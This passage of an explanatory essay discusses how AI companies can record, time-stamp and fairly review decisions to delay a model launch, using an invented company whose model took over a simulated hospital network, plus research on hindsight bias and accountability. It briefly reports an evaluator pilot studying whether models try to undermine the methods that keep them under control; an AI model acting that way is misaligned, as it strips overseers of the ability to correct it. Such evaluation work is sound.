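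The entry on conflicts of interest also addresses the suspicion that the company used safety as an excuse for a delay, which is otherwise very hard to dispel. If Brindle 4 had failed two other checks in April, the company might have welcomed a respectable reason for being late.

### A weak record of the same decision

Here is how Brindle might have recorded the same delay on 30 June, two weeks after the release:

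> After extensive testing, leadership had significant concerns that Brindle 4 could be misused. We considered all options and delayed the release as a precaution. We went ahead once appropriate safeguards were in place.

Almost any company could write this about almost any delay. It would read the same whether the model had succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts or Pickett had panicked over a newspaper article, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell a sound precaution from an unsound one.

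"Significant concerns" will also look bad however things turn out. After two quiet years, it will seem like an exaggeration. If criminals do attack a hospital with Brindle 4, the hospital's lawyers will quote it to show that the company knew about the danger. David Sencer's "strong possibility" of a swine flu pandemic had the same weakness. "Leadership" doesn't identify anyone, "all options" leaves critics free to assume that nobody thought of identity checks, and "appropriate" could describe any safeguard. The record also omits Joshi's objection.

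A record written late can also arouse suspicion. The College of Policing warns officers that people may see a record completed after harm has occurred as an attempt to slant or even falsify the story. A company that explains its caution after a smooth launch invites a milder version of this suspicion.

Reviewers need a good record to judge a decision fairly, but nobody has shown that reading one makes them fair-minded. The drawbridge experiment suggests that people can know the original evidence and still judge by the outcome.

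### Proving that nobody rewrote it

Simple rules help protect a paper log from being written or altered with hindsight. JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022) tells commanders to write entries at the first reasonable opportunity and to explain any delay of more than a few minutes. It also tells them to cross out mistakes with a single initialled line, so that the original stays legible, and to rule through blank spaces so that nobody can add text later.

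Anyone with the right password can change an electronic file, and usually its date as well, so electronic records need a way to show that they haven't been altered. One solution is a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws in April 2026. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, but with a capital H the string begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string.

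Brindle could use a hash as follows. Farr finishes the record and adds a long random number to the end, so that an outsider can't work out the text by hashing guesses. He calculates the hash and sends it to a time-stamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with its digital key, without seeing the record. In 2029 Brindle gives a reviewer the record and the random number, and the reviewer calculates the hash again. If it matches the stamped hash, the record existed in that form by the date on the stamp.

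A match does not show that the record was true or complete. Brindle could also have written two records on 4 May, one defending a delay and one defending a launch, and shown the reviewer whichever suited it. Brindle can make this harder by numbering its entries and including the previous entry's hash in each one. Removing or altering an entry would then break every later hash. A company could still keep two complete logs, unless it had told an outsider in advance which one was real.

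Depositing a full copy with an outsider, such as a notary, auditor or regulator, gives better protection. The outsider can notice if a contradictory record arrives, and the copy survives if the company loses its own. The copy would also still be good evidence if someone found a flaw in the hashing method, a worry that has become more realistic since Anthropic and OpenAI announced new weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026. But the outsider could leak it.

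### Evaluators as witnesses

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. The six work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

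METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether any finding relied heavily on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same approach would suit a decision record, where a witness could confirm that a dangerous test result exists and supports the stated reason for a delay, without printing the result.

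A reviewer of a precautionary decision needs to be able to check whether the reason a company gave in public was the reason it had in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small discrepancy that only an insider could have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

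OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under the terms set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

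Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Any of these groups could confirm in a few minutes that a record existed on a certain date. Confirming that the record fairly describes what the company knew is much harder, because the witness would have to see the raw test results and talk to the people who disagreed. METR might manage this at Anthropic, since Dario Amodei's pledge in September included letting evaluators verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Apollo and Transluce could vouch for some of OpenAI's test results, but their role is to study models and tests, not why executives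 chose a delay. Neither company seems to have asked its evaluators to witness decision records.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are serious objections to METR as a judge of Anthropic's decisions. They matter less for a witness who only confirms when a record was made, because that witness would have to lie about a simple fact to help the company. Losing access is also less of a danger if the witness already holds a copy of the record somewhere the company can't reach.

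### The drawbacks of writing it down

A frank record can hurt the company that wrote it, because an investigator can subpoena it. Having no record is also risky. JESIP warns commanders that they will struggle to justify actions they did not log, and the College of Policing thinks an officer with notes made at the time will be in a much better position at an inquiry or trial.

Which risk is larger depends on what the company decided. Brindle's record would help Pickett defend herself against angry shareholders. But if she had sided with Joshi, launched on time and then seen hospitals close, the same record, with its 4% and $1 billion figures, would be the most damaging document in the case. Companies will therefore be tempted to document their delays more carefully than their launches. A company should use the same form for both, so that reviewers don't see detailed records only of the decisions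 that make it look careful.

People are also less candid when they expect outsiders to read the record, so Brindle recorded its six numbers without names. Anonymity makes it easier to write 10% when the boss hopes for 1%, but then nobody can check whether the person who wrote 1% had a bonus at stake. Dissenters should choose for themselves whether to be named, since some will want the credit later.

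Dangerous details can go in a separate annex with its own hash, as long as the main record mentions the annex. Under a similar rule, Northern Ireland's Department of Finance publishes ministerial directions unless the matter must stay confidential.

Paperwork can also waste time. The College of Policing points out that officers who recorded every decision would have little time for anything else, and it lets them judge which decisions are serious, complex or controversial enough to record. A company might keep a full record only when a precaution costs more than $1 million, when the possible harm is grave or when a senior person objects. For an engineer who pauses a run under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the automatic log of the alert and a sentence of explanation should be enough. A form can also lead people to fill every box with phrases like "appropriate safeguards", and no list of fields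 prevents that. A two-page limit may help a little, because it leaves less room for padding.

In an emergency, record-keeping must not delay the response. JESIP tells commanders that urgent tasks come before its procedures. It also observes that later scrutiny concentrates on the earliest decisions, which people had the least time to write down. Similarly, HM Treasury allows shorter business cases for spending in a crisis, but reports that reviews of earlier crises found many of the usual protections at least as important as in normal times.

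A company could meet both needs with a short first entry, due within two working days of the decision. Brindle's might read:

> 29 April 2027. Yesterday Joan Pickett postponed Brindle 4 to 15 June because it took over a simulated hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts. We estimate a 1% to 10% chance of a real attack before 15 June if we launch on time. The main gap in the evidence is that we ran too few attempts. Pickett rejected identity checks, a cheaper option. Meera Joshi disagrees. We will next review the decision on 12 May.

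The first entry takes about ten minutes to write. The full record can follow within two weeks as a separate entry that marks anything the company has learned since the first, which nobody should edit afterwards. If Farr fell ill and completed the full record only after the outside firm had reported on 12 May, a critic might suspect him of adjusting the probability to fit the firm's findings. The range from 29 April, with an independent time stamp, would show what he had estimated before the firm reported.

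## How should a reviewer judge the decision, and what should still be blamed?

Even with a good record of the facts, reviewers can misread them if they know how things turned out. The best protection is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they learn the outcome. This procedure should also identify people who were right to fear a danger but handled it badly.

### The order of the review

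The review starts with a file compiled by someone who will not judge the decision. It contains the decision record, the raw test results and the advice, and leaves out everything written after the decision date. The file should also list checks that the decision-makers could have made but didn't, with the time and money each would probably have taken, but not what those checks later showed. Reviewers can then decide whether a check was worth making before they know whether it would have helped.

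Whoever compiles the file probably knows the outcome and may choose documents that fit it, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fit the ending they had read. Both the company and its critics should therefore be able to add documents, provided the documents predate the decision.

Several reviewers then read the file without knowing what happened next. This is outcome-blind review. Ideally they don't know what the company chose either. Each writes down a probability and a preferred option before talking to the others. They then read the company's choice and its reasons, and give four separate verdicts:

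1. Was there enough reason to do something?
2. Was the measure the right size, given the cheaper options?
3. Did it last the right length of time?
4. Was the public explanation accurate?

The third verdict requires evidence that arrived while the precaution was in force. Reviewers should get this evidence in stages, each stopping at a date when the company could have ended the precaution.

The reviewers learn the outcome only at this point, and then record what it shows about the danger, the tests and the next decision. They may still change a verdict, but only if they can point to something the decision-makers knew or could reasonably have found out. For example, an accident might lead investigators to a test result that someone had hidden.

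Reviewers are hard to blind in a famous case, because anyone who follows AI would recognise GPT-6.1 Astra under a false name. The simplest solution is to complete the blind stages within a few weeks of the decision, before there is an outcome, and seal the verdicts. A second panel can open them two years later.

### Which devices reduce the bias?

Some of the best evidence for blind review comes from radiology. In a lawsuit that was settled, four experts for the patient identified three findings on a CT scan that the original radiologist had not reported. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, mixed that scan with five others and sent them to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or what had happened to the patient. Two of the three findings appeared in none of the 31 reports, which suggests that fewer than one radiologist in ten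 would normally report them. Nineteen radiologists reported the third, a fractured vertebra. Carelessness alone doesn't explain these results, because 30 of the 31 found everything in a similar scan that had not led to a lawsuit, according to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*.

This was only one lawsuit, and the patient's experts also knew who was paying them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hindsight from that of partisanship. It does show that blind reviewers can still find fault, since most of them saw the fracture that the original radiologist had left out.

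Telling reviewers to concentrate on the decision process is a poor substitute for hiding the outcome from them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors each gave six diagnostic decisions a mark out of ten. The versions of each case differed only in a final sentence, which said whether the patient had done well or badly. The average mark was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or less was a fail. Yet most of the supervisors' comments were about the process, so they apparently believed they were assessing the trainees' reasoning.

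Warning people about hindsight bias does not work well either. The economist Colin Camerer told Medical Xpress (2012) that studies have found warnings alone ineffective, which fits the result of the drawbridge experiment.

The usual recommendation is to ask people how things might have gone differently. Roese and Vohs (2012), who reviewed the research, think considering other causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias. But the number of explanations matters. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. They told most of the students who had won, and asked some of those to list ways the other side could have won. The students then estimated how likely the reported result would have seemed if they had not known it.

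| What the students knew and did | Average probability of the reported result |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and had to list two ways | 54% |
| Knew, and had to list ten ways | 68% |

Listing ten ways the other side could have won made the bias worse. Students found it difficult, and seem to have concluded that the other side had never had much of a chance. Listing two may have helped a little, but the drop from 58% to 54% was small enough to be chance. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues report in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised the bias with such prompts, so the method is worth using with short lists. A reviewer looking back on two quiet years could describe two specific ways the feared attack might have happened. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend generating long lists of options in high-stakes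 AI work, which is reasonable advice for people making a decision but could backfire for people reviewing one.

Seeing what the decision-makers saw also seems to reduce reviewers' hindsight bias. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which one group tried to make sense of blurry photos and evaluators estimated how many people in the group had succeeded. Evaluators who looked at the same parts of the photos as the first group were less biased. Using moving dots to show evaluators where the first group had looked also reduced the bias. Interpreting a blurry photo is very different from assessing an AI model, but the result supports giving reviewers the original test logs in the order they arrived. A tidy reconstruction may increase hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualising data could have this effect.

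### Judging in stages

Courts already use a version of staged review. An American judge can split a trial so that the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. In 1963 Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan compared split and ordinary trials in a federal court in Chicago. They estimated that splitting saved about a fifth of the court's time. Defendants also won more often in the split trials. Jurors in the ordinary trials may have let sympathy affect their verdicts, but real trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

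Splitting a trial cannot reduce hindsight bias much, however, because the jury still knows that somebody got hurt. The jurors in the drawbridge case would have known about the flood even if nobody had mentioned the price of the ruined bakery. A review of a precaution can reduce the bias more, because it doesn't have to begin with an injury or even a complaint.

A closer model comes from a 1996 University of Washington study in which ten radiologists read mammograms and later reread five of the cases with a deliberately false medical history. On average, four of the ten changed their diagnosis, though only one changed the recommendation about a biopsy. Because the history can be useful, the researchers advised radiologists to reach a preliminary conclusion from the film first and then read the history. Reviewers should likewise reach a preliminary judgment about a precaution before they learn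 its outcome.

Reviewers may also be biased towards whoever hired them, so an intermediary should choose and pay them without saying who wanted the review. Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested this kind of arrangement, called blinding, on 275 mock jurors in a staged malpractice trial. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that jurors in such research find blinded experts more credible and side more often with the party that uses them. This isn't evidence that blinded experts are more accurate, but a company that wants the public to believe a favourable review has a good reason to use them.

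### Accountability for the process or the result?

The procedure mostly holds people accountable for how they decided. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, in which only results count. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on both and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed people who care about accuracy and the process, have a legitimate reason to ask, and have not revealed their own views.

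The last condition is easy to overlook. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people decide but is "not always good", and it sometimes leads them to conform to their audience. If executives know reviewers regard most AI dangers as science fiction, or as certain doom, they will probably learn to write what the reviewers like.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that laboratory studies tend to favour process accountability, but they doubt that the results apply to real organisations. Participants in those studies usually didn't know what their assessors considered a good process, so they had to think broadly. Companies usually write down the process they approve of, so employees can follow it even when it is defective and use it as an excuse if things go wrong.

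Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers spent almost ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave all the volunteers the same training and randomly assigned them to three groups. They scored one group only on accuracy and another on process, including how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their written reasons. They scored the third group equally on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong).

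| What counted | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a written reason changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |

The process group was the least accurate, and it fell further behind the accuracy group over the months. It explained its reasoning better, but readers who acted on its explanations improved their forecasts no more than those who acted on the other groups' explanations. The comparison was imperfect because the accuracy group got its scores about three times a month and the process group only monthly. Still, the result is a strong reason not to judge people by their paperwork alone.

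These forecasters had up to 137 questions with clear answers. A company that delays a model over a rare catastrophe has one question and may never learn the answer. If an attack doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 4% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0032, and one who gave it a 1% chance gets 0.0002. That difference is far too small to justify rewarding anyone, and if the delay prevented the attack, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score despite having made the worse forecast.

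Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call such warnings self-negating prophecies, because people act on them and so make them look wrong. Their example is Y2K, which they describe as still much debated. They also mention the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which forecasters justify exaggerating a danger by arguing that underestimating it would have been far worse. A reviewer should not accept this defence for an inflated probability, *p*. The formula already includes the size of the possible loss as *L*, so inflating *p* to reflect it counts the loss twice.

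Companies can still hold executives accountable for outcomes when their predictions can be checked. Before an outside firm repeats a test, each executive could forecast its result. If the model passes a set mark, an executive who gave this an 80% chance scores 0.08 and one who gave it a 20% chance scores 1.28, where lower is better. After 50 such forecasts, the company would know whose estimates deserve attention. The large decision that relies on those estimates still needs a review of the process behind it.

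### Abandoned landings and just culture

Airlines have long protected people who take precautions. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, the pilots are supposed to climb away and try again (to "go around"). This uses fuel, delays passengers and may turn out to have been unnecessary. Many airlines therefore have a no-fault policy, promising not to discipline pilots for going around.

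The policies have not been enough. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reported that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable by the industry's own criteria, and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those cases. In every 1,000 approaches, about 35 should end in a go-around for this reason and about one does. Nearly all the others land safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule. The foundation found that many managers knew about this and did little. Forgiving people who stop apparently does little good if the company also tolerates those who should have stopped and didn't.

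The same research also gives pilots a reason not to go around too readily. About one in ten reports of go-arounds described a potentially hazardous result, such as a pilot exceeding the aircraft's limits. Sunstein's point that precautions carry their own dangers applies even to go-arounds.

Aviation also has a general principle, called just culture, for separating mistakes from misconduct. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects front-line staff whose actions fit their experience and training, but adds that "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". In the United States, pilots who break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident.

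It can be difficult to tell an honest error from recklessness, and a bad outcome makes almost any error look reckless. The psychologist James Reason popularised a useful check called the substitution test, in which a reviewer considers whether someone else with the same training and information might have done the same. Blind reviewers can test this directly by making the decision themselves, instead of imagining what someone else would do. Semelka's 31 radiologists in effect did this for the radiologist in the lawsuit.

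The just culture approach fits an engineer who pauses a training run at three in the morning better than it fits a chief executive, because the engineer has little power and only half an hour to decide. The executive has advisers, weeks to think and often a financial interest in the decision, so should have to meet a higher standard before claiming an honest mistake.

### What still deserves blame

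A reasonable fear justifies doing something, but not necessarily what the decision-maker did. Ignoring less disruptive options is probably the most common fault. For example, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT without explaining why a milder order would not protect children. That criticism holds whether or not any child came to harm.

Exaggerating the evidence deserves blame even if the danger turns out to be worse than claimed. If swine flu had killed a million Americans in 1976, as the health secretary said it would, his statement would still have misrepresented what the scientists thought.

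Reviewers shouldn't blame a company for restricting a model just because someone accuses it of doing so for marketing, but they should blame it for hiding a commercial motive, because knowing about the motive lets them check the evidence more carefully.

Acting without legal authority, as in Denmark's mink cull, is a fault even when the danger is real. Keeping a precaution in place for too long, as in Auckland's lockdown, is also a fault.

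The hardest case is a company that caused the danger itself, such as OpenAI before its summer pause in 2026. The pause can be sound even if the earlier security was negligent, so reviewers should judge the two separately. They should not punish the negligence more severely because the company stopped. If anything, a company that stops promptly and reports honestly should get a lighter penalty, as pilots do, but one that waits until a journalist calls should not.

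### Reviewing decisions to go ahead

A critic could object that this protection will make managers too cautious. If a company punishes accidents but never punishes delays, a manager's safest policy is to delay at the slightest doubt, even when the chance of harm is far too small to justify a delay.

The opposite arrangement is no better. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use the term "accountability ping-pong" to describe how American intelligence agencies took the blame first for missing the September 11 attacks and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for raising an alarm, and after a false alarm it raises the threshold again. This changes which mistakes the agency makes without improving its ability to tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

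Reviewing decisions to go ahead as strictly as decisions to stop addresses both problems. The company should mix the two kinds of file and give them to reviewers who don't know which decision it made in each case. Suppose they read 15 delays and 15 launches. If they would have launched in six of the delays but delayed only one of the launches, the company is probably too cautious. If they disagree with six of each, its caution may be about right on average, but its tests or its judgement are poor, and moving its threshold for delaying won't help.

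Equal review also catches reckless launches that did no harm, which others have little reason to examine. Reviewing every small release this way would be expensive, so a company could review all its largest decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### Brindle's delay under review

Suppose the outside firm that repeated the hospital test for Brindle, the invented company, reported 17 successes in 100 attempts, so the delay ran its full six weeks, to 15 June 2027. Five reviewers who read the file that summer without knowing Brindle's choice put the chance of a real attack at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%. Using Brindle's other figures, the reviewer who said 1% would have launched as planned, those who said 2% and 3% would have launched with identity checks, and those who said 5% and 8% would have chosen the delay.

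| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Enough reason to act? | Yes. Four of the five would have done something. |
| Right size? | Reasonable, though only two would have chosen it. The record compared the cheaper options fairly. |
| Right length? | One week too long. The new filter was ready on 8 June, but Brindle waited for a launch party it had booked for the 15th. |
| Accurate explanation? | No. A press release said the model could "shut down any hospital in the country". |

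The reviewers sealed these verdicts. The second panel learned very little from the fact that criminals had not attacked any hospitals with the model by 2029. It learned more from the outside firm, which spent three months examining the simulation in 2028 and found a fault that had let the model in. The delay had therefore been unnecessary. But nobody at Brindle knew about the fault in April 2027, and nobody could have found it in a few days, so the verdict that there was enough reason to act still stood. Brindle should change how it checks its simulations.

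Joan Pickett, the chief executive, should therefore face no penalty for ordering the delay. But she should have to explain the extra week, which cost Brindle and its customers about $3 million. Whoever approved the press release should answer for it.

The reviewers also read the file on the launch of the previous model, Brindle 3, and criticised that launch even though the model never did any harm and nobody had ever complained. Brindle 3 had failed in all 20 of its simulated attacks, and the company had written "no risk" on the form. But a model that succeeds 17% of the time could still fail 20 times in a row by chance, and nobody had asked for more attempts.
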